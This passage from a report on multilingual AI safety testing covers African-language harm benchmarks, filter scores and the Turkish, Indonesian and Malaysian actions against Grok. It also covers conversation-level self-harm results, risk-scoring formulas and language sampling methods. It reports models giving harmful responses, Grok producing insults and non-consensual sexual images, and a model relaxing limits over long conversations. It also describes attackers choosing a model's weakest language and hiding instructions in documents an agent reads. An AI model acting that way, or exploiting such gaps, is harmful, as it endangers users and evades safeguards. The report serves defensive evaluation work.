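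The average for African-language requests in an African setting was 20.5%, below the roughly 26.5% that adding the two increases would give. So a developer still has to test Nigerian subjects in Hausa, even if it knows how much worse a model does in Hausa and how much worse the model does on Nigerian subjects in English.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of place, because the adapted requests also contain more names and details than the originals. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets are not exact equivalents. A request about a named exam in a named country might be harder to handle safely wherever that country is. To test this, the study would have needed equally detailed requests set in a place such as Ohio. Developers may also have trained their models on the original requests, which have been public since 2024.

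Deflected responses make the African-language figures harder to interpret. Grok 4.3 gave fewer harmful responses to the African-setting requests in African languages (8.7%) than in English (20%), but it also deflected more of them (12% against 3%), so it appeared safer partly because it did not understand some requests. Native speakers who checked 1,500 responses in six African languages agreed with GPT-4.1's labels only 65% of the time, so small differences in those columns mean little. Refusals also help explain GPT-5.2's low rates, since it refused 72% of the harmless English requests.

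The benchmark also contains 343 harmful requests that people in Nigeria wrote from scratch, without having seen JailbreakBench. They cover subjects that the American collection lacks, such as local government and regional conflicts. When translating them into languages of East or Southern Africa, translators changed the details to fit those regions. In English, Opus 4.8 gave harmful responses to 19.8% of the requests and GPT-5.2 to 9.3%. These results show that local writers can find failures that an adapted American test misses, but they do not estimate how often Nigerians receive harmful responses, because the researchers had discarded any request that GPT-5.2 trivially refused.

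Many Africans mix English with another language in one sentence, and the researchers also tested requests written this way. Mixed requests drew fewer deflections than requests wholly in an African language, but the share of harmful responses rose in some cases and fell in others. A test that uses only textbook Yoruba therefore leaves out a common way of writing in Lagos, and its results may not apply to mixed requests.

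### Whether a filter can apply local rules

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the safety filters that run alongside a model can apply rules suited to a particular African country. Its material came from a Google project in which 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote difficult questions about Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda.

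For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one of them. The researchers translated the rules and conversations into ten African languages with Google Translate and discarded poor translations, which left 2,307 test items. They scored 15 models with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Six of the 15 models show the range:

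| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 models scored lower when everything was in an African language than when it was in English. The setting was African in both cases, so the drop reflects language and translation rather than place.

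The effect of place is easier to see within the English column. The ten models that could accept the local rules as input scored between 82 and 99. The five filters with fixed categories of harm, which include CultureGuard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3, scored between 37 and 87. The groups also differ in training and size, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. But the high scores suggest that a model can apply a local rule in English once someone has written it down. The conversations may have been easy to judge, since models wrote them to either follow or break the rules.

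Eleven of the 15 did better on African-language conversations when the rules stayed in English, possibly because Google Translate translated the rules badly. Before the researchers removed poor translations, the Igbo rules had an average quality score of 42.6%, compared with 92.4% for the Igbo conversations. Afterward, only 98 test items remained in Igbo and 39 in Nyanja (another name for Chichewa). For most languages, no native speaker checked the translations.

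Abdullahi and colleagues also compared subjects, but only in English. The average error rate was 6.5% for politics and government, 6.3% for culture and religion, 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education. They suggest that models do worse where the right response depends more on local norms. That is plausible, but the 0.8-point difference between politics and health is too small to justify moving tests from health to politics, especially since a wrong answer about medicine can do more damage.

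### How three governments responded to Grok

Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia have all taken action against Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Local testing could have helped in Turkey, but a tester anywhere could have found the failure that led Indonesia and Malaysia to act.

On July 9, 2025, a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and religious values. A Turkish internet law expert put the number at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). A Reuters report in The Star, *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), also describes a block on some content only, though the Turkish news site Bianet called the order a nationwide ban on Grok. In September, another court order covered Grok's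 whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reported that nobody had yet enforced it.

Tests before Grok's original release might not have found the problem, because the insults followed an update that had reportedly relaxed the safety filters, but tests of the update probably would have. A few dozen provocative questions in Turkish about Erdoğan, Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad would have been enough if vulgar responses were at all common. Around the same time, Grok also produced posts that critics said were antisemitic and praised Hitler, so tests in English could have revealed that the filters had weakened. But a grader using an American rubric might have passed an insult to a foreign president, so xAI would have needed someone who knew Turkish law. It would also have had to decide whether to count illegal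 political speech as a failure, since many people would say that a model that refuses to mock a president has failed its users.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Communications minister Meutya Hafid called this "digital-based violence," according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. The ministry was still blocking the chatbot on January 26 while it waited for proof that Grok met its requirements (The Star, *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance*, 2026). Malaysia had also moved against Grok by January 12 (Ang, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, 2026).

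xAI could have caught this failure before release without testing in Indonesia or Malaysia. An English-speaking tester in California could have uploaded a photograph of a clothed person and asked Grok to undress them. Knowledge of the two countries would mainly have helped xAI foresee how quickly their governments would act. Governments from Europe to Asia had condemned the images before Indonesia acted. Two days before Indonesia's action, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it tried to repair its safeguards, according to a news report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

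These cases are a poor guide to where models fail most. They all involve one company, and they became known because offensive material spread in public. If a model gives a farmer in Malawi the wrong dose of a medicine in a private conversation, a minister is unlikely to hear of it. A developer that waited for official complaints would learn mostly about failures involving politics and sexual images, and very little about those involving health.

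### Single requests and long conversations

How people use a model affects its failures as much as what they ask about. Anthropic tests suicide and self-harm both with single requests and with whole conversations, and does the same for child safety. These are its September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1, with margins of error in brackets:

| Subject and product | Single requests with a harmless response | Conversations with appropriate responses throughout |
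|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, API without a system prompt | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 60% (± 14) |
| Self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, API without a system prompt | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% (± 0.05) | 100% |

Other companies build products on the model through its API. The 99.3% for single responses and the 60% for long conversations are based on different standards, so the 39-point gap does not measure how much less safe the model is in long conversations. A single response passes if it does not facilitate harm, whereas a conversation has to satisfy its rubric throughout, while a simulated user tries to steer the model toward harm. The rubrics also differ between subjects, so the scores of 60% for self-harm and 84% for child safety do not show that the model handles self-harm worse.

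Having more chances to fail would explain only part of the 60% result. If a conversation contained ten responses and each failed independently at the single-request rate of 0.7%, about 93% of conversations would contain no failure. The rest of the gap must come from stricter grading, harder messages, or the model becoming less careful as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers saw some of this decline in care. Across several subjects, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

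In the self-harm conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping because it can bring relief. It also sometimes reinforced users' fears about seeking help, though always in responses that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. A tester who sent only single requests would probably miss this, since users may not mention a fear of helplines until they have rejected the model's first suggestion.

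The right response to that fear depends on the country. Reviewers approved when the model did not promise that crisis lines never involve the emergency services. Where police attend such calls, or where attempting suicide is a crime, a false promise could do serious harm. A rubric for these conversations therefore needs local facts about who answers the phone and what they may do next.

The same test can fairly compare the model with and without the system prompt. On self-harm, the claude.ai system prompt raised the share of conversations handled appropriately from 60% to 94%. Before the launch, Anthropic had added wording to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective. In an account of its work on user well-being, Anthropic says it runs evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly.

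If the wide margin on the 60% is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 50 independent conversations, or about seven per language if they were spread evenly over seven languages. With so few, a language in which the model failed 40% of the time could look the same as one in which it failed 10%. A developer that wants conversation results for each language would need to run many more conversations.

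### Advice for asylum seekers in English and Farsi

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* comes closest to testing one use, for one group of people, in two languages. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English, with matching versions in Farsi. Most were questions an asylum seeker might ask a chatbot, such as whether parents in Iran could send money by cryptocurrency and which sanctions rules exempt education. One researcher, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience with refugee issues, rated three models' responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe and compliant with the study's policy).

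| Model | Human rating, English | Human rating, Farsi | FlowJudge rating, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.60 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.74 |

All three models gave worse advice in Farsi, although the people and their problems were the same. The difference was small for Gemini and more than half a point for Mistral Small. With 30 scenarios and a single rater, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the fact that all three did worse in Farsi fits the evidence on languages.

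FlowJudge, an automatic filter, did not detect the decline. Its ratings in the table are averages over an English and a Farsi version of the same policy. It rated Mistral's Farsi responses 1.2 points higher than the human did, and the English ones 0.4 points higher. Another filter, Glider, was stricter but erratic. When the researchers changed only the policy's language from English to Farsi, Glider's rating shifted by two or more points on a five-point scale in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

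Some failures were factual. When the researchers asked how long an Iranian in Milan has to appeal against a rejected asylum claim, the models gave periods of around 15 or 30 days, and their English and Farsi responses were inconsistent. FlowJudge rated such advice as factual even though it could not look up Italian law. Someone who trusts the longer period when the shorter one applies could lose the right to appeal. A standard safety test would miss this error because the question is harmless and the response sounds helpful.

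### Combinations without evidence

These studies cover only a few of the many combinations of language, region and use. TukaBench and *UbuntuGuard* concern sub-Saharan Africa, and the asylum study concerns speakers of one language. None of them measures how good a model's health advice is outside English. *UbuntuGuard* includes health, but its error rate for that subject comes from English conversations and describes filters, not the advice itself. The three studies also tested models that write text, not agents that fill in a form or send a payment. An agent that misunderstands a local rule could submit the wrong asylum application, not just describe it wrongly.

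Developers should therefore not calculate a failure rate for an untested context by combining figures for its language, region and use. Suppose a clinic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, wants to build a Hausa counselling service on the bare model. Anthropic does not name the languages of the conversations behind its 60% figure, and TukaBench's Hausa results come from single requests for help with something harmful. Neither source can replace a set of Hausa conversations about distress, graded by someone who knows what happens in Kano when a person calls for help.

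## Listing the candidate contexts and scoring their risk

A developer can decide to test the clinic in Kano only if its counselling service, or something like it, is on the list of candidates. It could easily be missing, because the clinic's patients never open the developer's own app, few conversations are in Hausa, and a worldwide ranking of popular uses doesn't include clinic counselling. The developer has to build the list from several kinds of information, then score each entry for the harm that people could suffer there.

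### From launch countries to contexts

The best starting point is the list of countries where the developer will offer the product, because the developer knows these before anyone has used the product. For each country, the developer lists the languages people would use with the product, drawing on censuses and local staff. It then adds languages that appear in existing traffic from that country, which can include those of groups that a list of official languages leaves out, such as Ukrainian speakers in Poland and Nepali speakers in Qatar. Adding the uses to these countries and languages gives the invented assistant's frame the 3,060 contexts counted earlier.

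One language name can cover several varieties. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021), Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig compared how well question-answering systems served speakers of different varieties. The systems served speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania about 10% less well than Swahili speakers in Kenya. They served the spoken varieties of Arabic about equally well, but all of them worse than Modern Standard Arabic. These systems are old, but the comparison shows why testers shouldn't assume that results from Nairobi hold in Dar es Salaam.

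The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) advises developers to account for dialects, scripts and mixed languages as well (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Giving each variant its own row would make the list several times longer. A note on an existing row is usually enough. For example, the row for Yoruba in Nigeria could have a note that some of its prompts should mix Yoruba with English. A variant needs its own row only if it is likely to change the failure rate or the harm.

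The same rule applies to product surfaces, the different products through which people reach a model. Claude Fable 5.1 handled self-harm conversations much better on claude.ai than through the bare API, so those two surfaces need separate rows for that use. People also work differently on each surface, as Anthropic (2026) found in its June 2026 Economic Index report, a study of how people use Claude. Among sessions that produced a blog post or article, the median had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. A test made of long conversations would suit the chat app and Cowork but not Claude Code, where the model does most of the work alone.

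### Finding the uses without reading conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both study how people use their assistants without having staff read the conversations. At OpenAI, software removes personal details, a language model gives each message a label from a fixed set, and a program counts the labels. OpenAI then adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can learn much about any single message from the published figures.

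The newest release, version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals, covers a million ChatGPT messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through its 24 files and found large changes in what people ask for:

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
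| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help, including programming and maths | 13.5% | 4.6% |

A developer that still divided its tests by the 2024 mix would run almost three times as many tests on technical help as it should, and less than a quarter as many on images. But some of the programming may have moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Signals leaves out, so a fall in one product's traffic does not prove that people have stopped using the model for that purpose.

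The mix of uses also differs between countries. In India, coding questions run at nearly three times the global median and education questions at nearly twice, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) breaks work use down more finely, into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. Where a developer has the data, it should use each country's own mix rather than the global one.

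The dates of the sample also affect which uses appear in it. Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each used seven days of data, but the June report uses conversations from every day of a longer period. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer that samples its logs only from Monday to Friday will underestimate some of the uses in which a bad response does the most damage.

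Labels for the kind of help users want are also a poor guide to harm. One of OpenAI's labels covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care together, so a question about insulin counts the same as one about shampoo. A developer needs to split such labels by what could go wrong. It also has to add rare uses by hand, from complaints, incident reports and the advice of people who know the region, because the most popular uses cover little of the total. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in late 2025 and only 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder.

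A random sample may also contain too few conversations in small languages to show in detail what people use them for. The invented assistant's forty smaller languages average 0.25% of its conversations each, so a random sample of a million would contain 2,500 in a language of that size. If 8% of those were about health, the developer would have 200 health conversations, enough to establish that people ask about health but too few to find out which illnesses they ask about in each country. The developer can solve this by sampling the same number of conversations from every language when looking for uses, and using the true proportions when estimating exposure.

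Outsiders can't run this count themselves. Rijo lists breakdowns of the Signals data by country, age, subscription plan and several other characteristics, but not by language, so they can't look up health questions in Hausa, for example. They could ask a developer to run the count. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use and Anthropic collected the aggregate data for them.

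### People whom past traffic misses

Traffic data covers only people who already use a product, and they are richer than the people who may use it next. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with the level expected from its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the expected level, Indonesia's 0.36 times, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. A test plan that weights countries by traffic would therefore give each working-age person in Singapore 23 times the weight of one in Nigeria. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use relative to its working-age population. If that relationship holds across the range of incomes, a country with half the income per person would have almost 40% lower use. In January 2026, Anthropic still found that income explained the uneven adoption well.

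Use in poorer countries can grow faster than developers update their testing plans. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. Among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most in share of users. Burmese is also one of the languages in which small open models did badly. A developer that ranked languages by 2023 traffic would have placed Burmese far too low.

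Some of the product's users are missing from the figures. OpenAI assigns each user to the language they use in the most messages. A woman in Kano who writes in English about her job and sometimes in Hausa about a sick child therefore counts as an English speaker. The Signals sample also leaves out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training. A developer relying on it would see little of how hospitals, schools and their pupils use the model.

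Low traffic may be a symptom of failure. People who get nonsense in Hausa will probably switch to English or give up, and the developer will see few Hausa conversations and conclude that Hausa needs few tests.

For each context, the developer should record both the present exposure and a forecast for the period until the next evaluation, and use the higher. For a country that already has some traffic, the developer can estimate the exposure if use rose to the level of a somewhat richer country. If Nigeria rose to Indonesia's level on Anthropic's index, its exposure would be 1.8 times as high. For a country with no traffic yet, the developer can apply the share of internet users who adopted the product in a similar country. These forecasts will often be wrong, but leaving the exposure at zero assumes that nobody there will use the product.

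### A score for ordinary use

With the list complete, the developer can estimate how much harm each context would produce among people who use the model in good faith:

score = exposure × expected failure rate × severity × chance that nothing else catches the failure

Exposure is the number of conversations a month. The expected failure rate is the developer's best guess before testing, preferably based on earlier tests of the same model. Severity is the harm from a typical failure, measured against some unit, such as the harm from one wrong answer in a pupil's homework. The last factor accounts for anything else that might stop the harm, such as an automatic filter or a pharmacist who notices the wrong dose. Multiplying every factor except exposure gives the context's risk weight, which is the expected harm from one conversation.

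Suppose the invented assistant has 100 million conversations a month. Each of the ten widely used languages then has 3 million on average, and each of the forty smaller ones has 250,000. All the inputs below are invented too:

| Context | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Severity | Chance uncaught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, English, United States | 2,400,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 0.2 | 48,000 |
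| Schoolwork, English, United States | 6,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 30,000 |
| Health, Hausa, Nigeria | 20,000 | 5% | 20 | 0.8 | 16,000 |
| Health, Portuguese, Brazil | 240,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.25 | 12,000 |

The Hausa context has one-twelfth as many conversations as the Brazilian one but a higher score. Its risk weight is 0.8, compared with 0.02 for health questions in American English, so the expected harm per conversation is 40 times as high in Hausa as it is for those questions.

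The Hausa failure rate is the shakiest number in the table, since the studies of African languages did not measure health advice. With the other inputs fixed, the ranking changes as follows:

| Failure rate in Hausa | Score | Rank among the four |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,400 | Fourth |
| 5% | 16,000 | Third |
| 10% | 32,000 | Second |
| 20% | 64,000 | First |

Hausa could rank anywhere from first to last, which is a reason to run a small test there early, before settling the rest of the plan. One hundred graded conversations would easily distinguish a failure rate of 2% from 20%, though not 5% from 10%. Exposure affects the score as much as the failure rate does, so a fourfold rise in Hausa traffic would also move it to first place.

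Severity is partly a value judgment, and the choice of scale can change the ranking. If the developer rated severity from 1 to 5 and gave health failures a 5 instead of the table's 20, the score for health questions in American English would fall to 12,000, and schoolwork would rank first. A five-point scale puts harms in order, but multiplying by it treats the worst harm as only five times as bad as the mildest. It is better to ask how many wrong homework answers would be as bad as one wrong dose. People will disagree about the number, so the developer should publish the one it used.

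A developer can easily make two mistakes when estimating the chance that nothing else catches the failure. The first is to count the filter twice, by including it here when the failure rate was already measured on the finished product with the filter running. The second is to overlook that safeguards tend to fail together. A filter trained mostly on English is likely to miss harmful responses in the same languages where the model produces them. Using the American figure of 0.2 for Hausa would have lowered the score from 16,000 to 4,000. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Doing so would also give the developer better estimates for both factors in the score.

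### A separate list for deliberate misuse

This score is no use against people who want the model to cause harm, because they can choose the language. Suppose the safeguards fail on 1% of harmful requests in every language but one, and on 40% in that one, which supplies one conversation in ten thousand. Weighted by traffic, the average failure rate is 1.004%. An attacker who finds the weak language gets 40%. The calculation for deliberate misuse has to use the worst case:

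misuse score = number of capable attackers × highest success rate in any language × severity × chance that nothing else catches the failure

The score does not include the number of speakers. That number has some influence on risk because attackers may first try the languages they know, and the Forum includes both speaker population and regional threat activity among its criteria for coverage. But translation tools make it easier for attackers to use other languages, and the Forum recommends a broader choice of languages for adversarial tests than for tests of ordinary use.

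Each entry on this list combines a serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, with a way of wording the request. The list should include languages the developer does not offer, since not offering Zulu, for example, doesn't stop the model from reading it. It should also include mixed languages, unusual scripts, and instructions hidden in foreign-language documents that an agent reads. The country usually matters less than in ordinary use, but the Forum points out that a response can be more dangerous where a country has few controls on access to biological materials.

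"Weakest" should mean most useful to an attacker, not least likely to refuse. A garbled Hmong answer to a request about a pathogen breaks the model's rules but doesn't help the attacker much. The Forum wants tests for these risks to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than with the resources they already have. Measuring it requires experts in the weapon or the attack as well as people fluent in the language.

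Such experts are scarce, so a developer might screen many languages automatically and send the experts to the few that do worst. Testing 50 requests in each of 100 languages would cost about $50 at one cent per request. But the worst result is partly bad luck. If the true failure rate were 5% in every language, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one language showed a rate of 14% or more. The developer should retest the languages that look worst with new requests before concluding that they are the weakest.

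### Weighting languages by a power of their speakers

For ordinary use, a developer may feel that a small language deserves more attention than its numbers bring it. Blasi and colleagues provide a formula for choosing how much more. It raises each language's number of speakers to a power a, between 0 and 1, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

weight of a language = (its speakers)ᵃ ÷ sum of (speakers)ᵃ over all languages

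Every speaker counts equally when a = 1, and every language counts equally when a = 0. When a = 0.5, each language is weighted by the square root of its number of speakers. For languages with 400 million, 100 million and 1 million speakers, the weights are in the ratio 20 : 10 : 1, so the largest language gets 20/31 of the total.

| Speakers | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 79.8% | 64.5% | 33.3% |
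| 100 million | 20.0% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 3.2% | 33.3% |

One speaker of the smallest language counts as much as 20 speakers of the largest at a = 0.5, and as much as 400 at a = 0.

Blasi and colleagues devised the weights to measure how well language technology serves the world. They score a system's quality in each language from 0 to 1, multiply each score by the language's weight and add up the results. Suppose a system scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 in the three languages above. Its overall score is 0.94 with a = 1, 0.91 with a = 0.5 and 0.68 with a = 0. So even with square-root weights (a = 0.5), the overall score barely reflects that the system is almost useless to a million people.

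The languages ranked as most in need of improvement depended on the power to which each language's number of speakers was raised. Giving every speaker equal weight favored populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. A compromise between weighting speakers equally and weighting languages equally favored Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Oromo, which have many speakers but poor language technology. Moving closer to equal weight for each language favored very small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

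Unlike traffic, speaker counts have the advantage of including people the product has not reached, but they also include people with no internet access and count bilingual people in both languages. Blasi and colleagues assume that everyone listed as a speaker can use the standard form of the language, which they admit is an oversimplification. The weights also do not account for how much harm a failure does. A developer could apply the power to its forecast of exposure instead of to speaker counts, and keep the risk weight as a separate factor.

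### Most users or the worst served

The right value of a depends on what a developer owes to whom, so no experiment can determine it. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) contrasts two answers from political philosophy. A utilitarian designer tries to minimize total harm. A Rawlsian designer, following the philosopher John Rawls, tries to minimize the harm to the worst-off person. The ordinary-use score is utilitarian, since it adds up expected harm regardless of how that harm is distributed.

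One argument for using the total is that a wrong dose is as bad for an English speaker as for a Hausa speaker, and there are many more conversations in English. In the invented example, halving the failures in American health questions would remove 24,000 units of harm, while eliminating every failure in the Hausa context would remove 16,000. A developer that chose Hausa for fairness would therefore leave more people injured. Speakers of large languages also include poor people, such as those in Lagos who write in English and those in Bihar who write in Hindi. And the score already favors people who are badly served, because their higher failure rates and weaker safeguards make one Hausa conversation count as much as 40 American ones.

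Defenders of the worst served can reply that the numbers in that sum are not neutral. Hausa has few conversations partly because its speakers are poorer and partly because earlier developers built for other people. Blasi and colleagues found that the size of the economy behind a language predicted the number of research papers about it better than its number of users did. A developer that follows traffic will keep testing the languages of richer speakers. Rawls argues that people should choose rules as if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. Someone who might turn out to speak only Hausa, with no doctor nearby, would want protection against the worst outcome. A simpler argument is that a company that offers Hausa in its language menu invites people to rely on the product in Hausa, so it owes them a working product however many English speakers it also has.

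In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) favor the Rawlsian approach for choosing between language models. A serious drawback of applying it strictly is that it considers only the worst off. If Hausa has the highest failure rate, an improvement for millions of Portuguese speakers would not count, and the developer would have to keep spending on Hausa until no further improvement was possible or another language had a higher failure rate. The veil-of-ignorance argument for this approach is also less decisive than it looks, because a person who did not know which language they would speak could reasonably prepare for the most likely ones.

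Strict equality is harder to defend than either. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's errors across languages. A model that failed on 20% of requests in every language would meet that definition, while one that failed on 1% in English and 5% in Hausa would not, even though it fails less often in both languages.

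Serving the most speakers and treating languages equally do not always conflict. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) tested ways of getting a model to decline questions it would answer wrongly. When the model reviewed its answers in English, it was competitive on a measure that weights languages by number of speakers but did worse on one that weights them equally. When it reviewed them in several related languages, it did better on both. *UniMax* (2023), a study of how to choose training text, gives each language a nearly equal share where there is enough text, and calls for future methods that consider both speakers and languages.

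The most defensible compromise is probably for the developer to test every language it offers well enough to detect serious failures, and to withdraw or restrict the product where it can't afford to. It then spends the rest of the evaluation budget according to expected harm. This floor addresses the argument from responsibility without committing the whole budget to one language, and the Forum also suggests a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. It still prevents less total harm than allocating the whole budget by expected harm, because some of those tests would have found more problems in English.

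An outsider can ask a developer which value of *a* it used and whether it set a floor. No value of *a* gives zero weight to a language that has speakers. A developer that tests only seven of its 51 languages therefore needs a different justification, such as that results in the seven can predict results in the other 44.

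## Picking languages that can stand for the rest

Results in seven languages are a better guide to the other 44 if every untested language has a similar one among the seven. Linguists have long chosen such samples, because they also make claims about thousands of languages after studying a few. A developer can also use its results in some languages to predict results in others, but most of the evidence on how well that works comes from mathematics questions.

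### Random, probability and variety samples

Researchers who build multilingual tests mostly choose languages for which data already exist, a practice called convenience sampling. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 language technology papers that claimed typological diversity, meaning that their languages differed in grammatical structure. The median paper used 11 languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish each appeared in more than half of the papers, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. One paper that claimed diversity covered only English, French and Spanish.

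Linguists have more deliberate methods. A random sample, drawn without regard to what the languages are like, can show how common a problem is, but it has to be large because a small one may consist mostly of similar languages. A random draw of seven from the assistant's 51 languages would also leave out English 86% of the time. In a probability sample, the languages are as independent of one another as possible, so that no group of near-identical languages counts several times. (Statisticians use the term differently, for a sample in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.) A variety sample covers the widest possible range of structures, including rare ones, and so tests a claim against extreme cases. A developer needs something like a probability sample to get a fair picture across its languages, and a variety sample to learn how bad the results could get.

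### Measuring how far apart two languages are

Most of the same researchers later turned both aims into procedures a program can run. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, start from Grambank, a database that describes the grammar of 2,467 languages and dialects through 195 questions, such as whether the language has definite articles. Six of the questions, all about word order, don't have yes-or-no answers, so they split these into further questions that do. Each language then becomes a list of 209 ones and zeros, with gaps where the answer is unknown. The researchers drop any language missing more than a quarter of its answers.

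The distance between two languages depends on how many answers differ, with an adjustment for the gaps:

distance = √[ (209 ÷ questions answered for both languages) × number of those answers that differ ]

If Grambank has 180 answers for both languages and 45 of them differ, the distance is √(209/180 × 45), or about 7.2. The researchers then rescale all the distances to run from 0 to 1. On a similar scale called lang2vec, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese.

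With the distances in hand, a program can choose the sample in either of two ways. MaxSum, the method for variety samples, looks for the largest total distance:

1. Take the language whose distances to all the others add up to the most.
2. Add the language farthest from it.
3. Keep adding the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, until the sample is big enough.

MaxMin, the method for probability samples, begins with the same two languages. Each step after that adds the remaining language that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

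### An example with five languages

Suppose a developer can test three of five languages, with these invented distances:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.48 | – | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 | – | 0.42 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | – |
| Total | 2.20 | 2.13 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.70 |

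E has the largest total, so both methods start there, and both then add A, the language farthest from E. They differ on the third choice:

| Candidate | Distance to E | Distance to A | Sum (MaxSum) | Smaller of the two (MaxMin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.20 | **1.08** | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **0.50** |
| D | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.42 |

MaxSum picks B because it is far from E, even though B is very similar to A. MaxMin picks C instead. MaxMin's sample is better for a developer that wants tested languages to stand for untested ones, because the languages it leaves out are closer to tested ones. It leaves out B, which is 0.20 from A, and D, which is 0.30 from C. MaxSum's sample leaves out C and D, which are 0.48 and 0.42 from their nearest tested languages.

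Both methods are shortcuts because they never reconsider an earlier choice. Checking all ten possible sets of three confirms that they still find the best answers here. There are about 13 billion ways to choose ten languages from 51, and far more ways to choose 20 from all of Grambank than any computer could check.

### Whether the chosen languages represent the others

Ploeger and colleagues tested their samples on sorting Bible verses into six topics, a task with existing results in 1,506 languages. They compared the average accuracy of four language models over all 1,506 languages with the average over samples of 20 languages. The "most used" sample contains the languages that appear most often in papers claiming linguistic diversity. The figures for random samples are averages over ten draws.

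| Model | All languages | Most used | Random | MaxMin | MaxSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7% | 39.7% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
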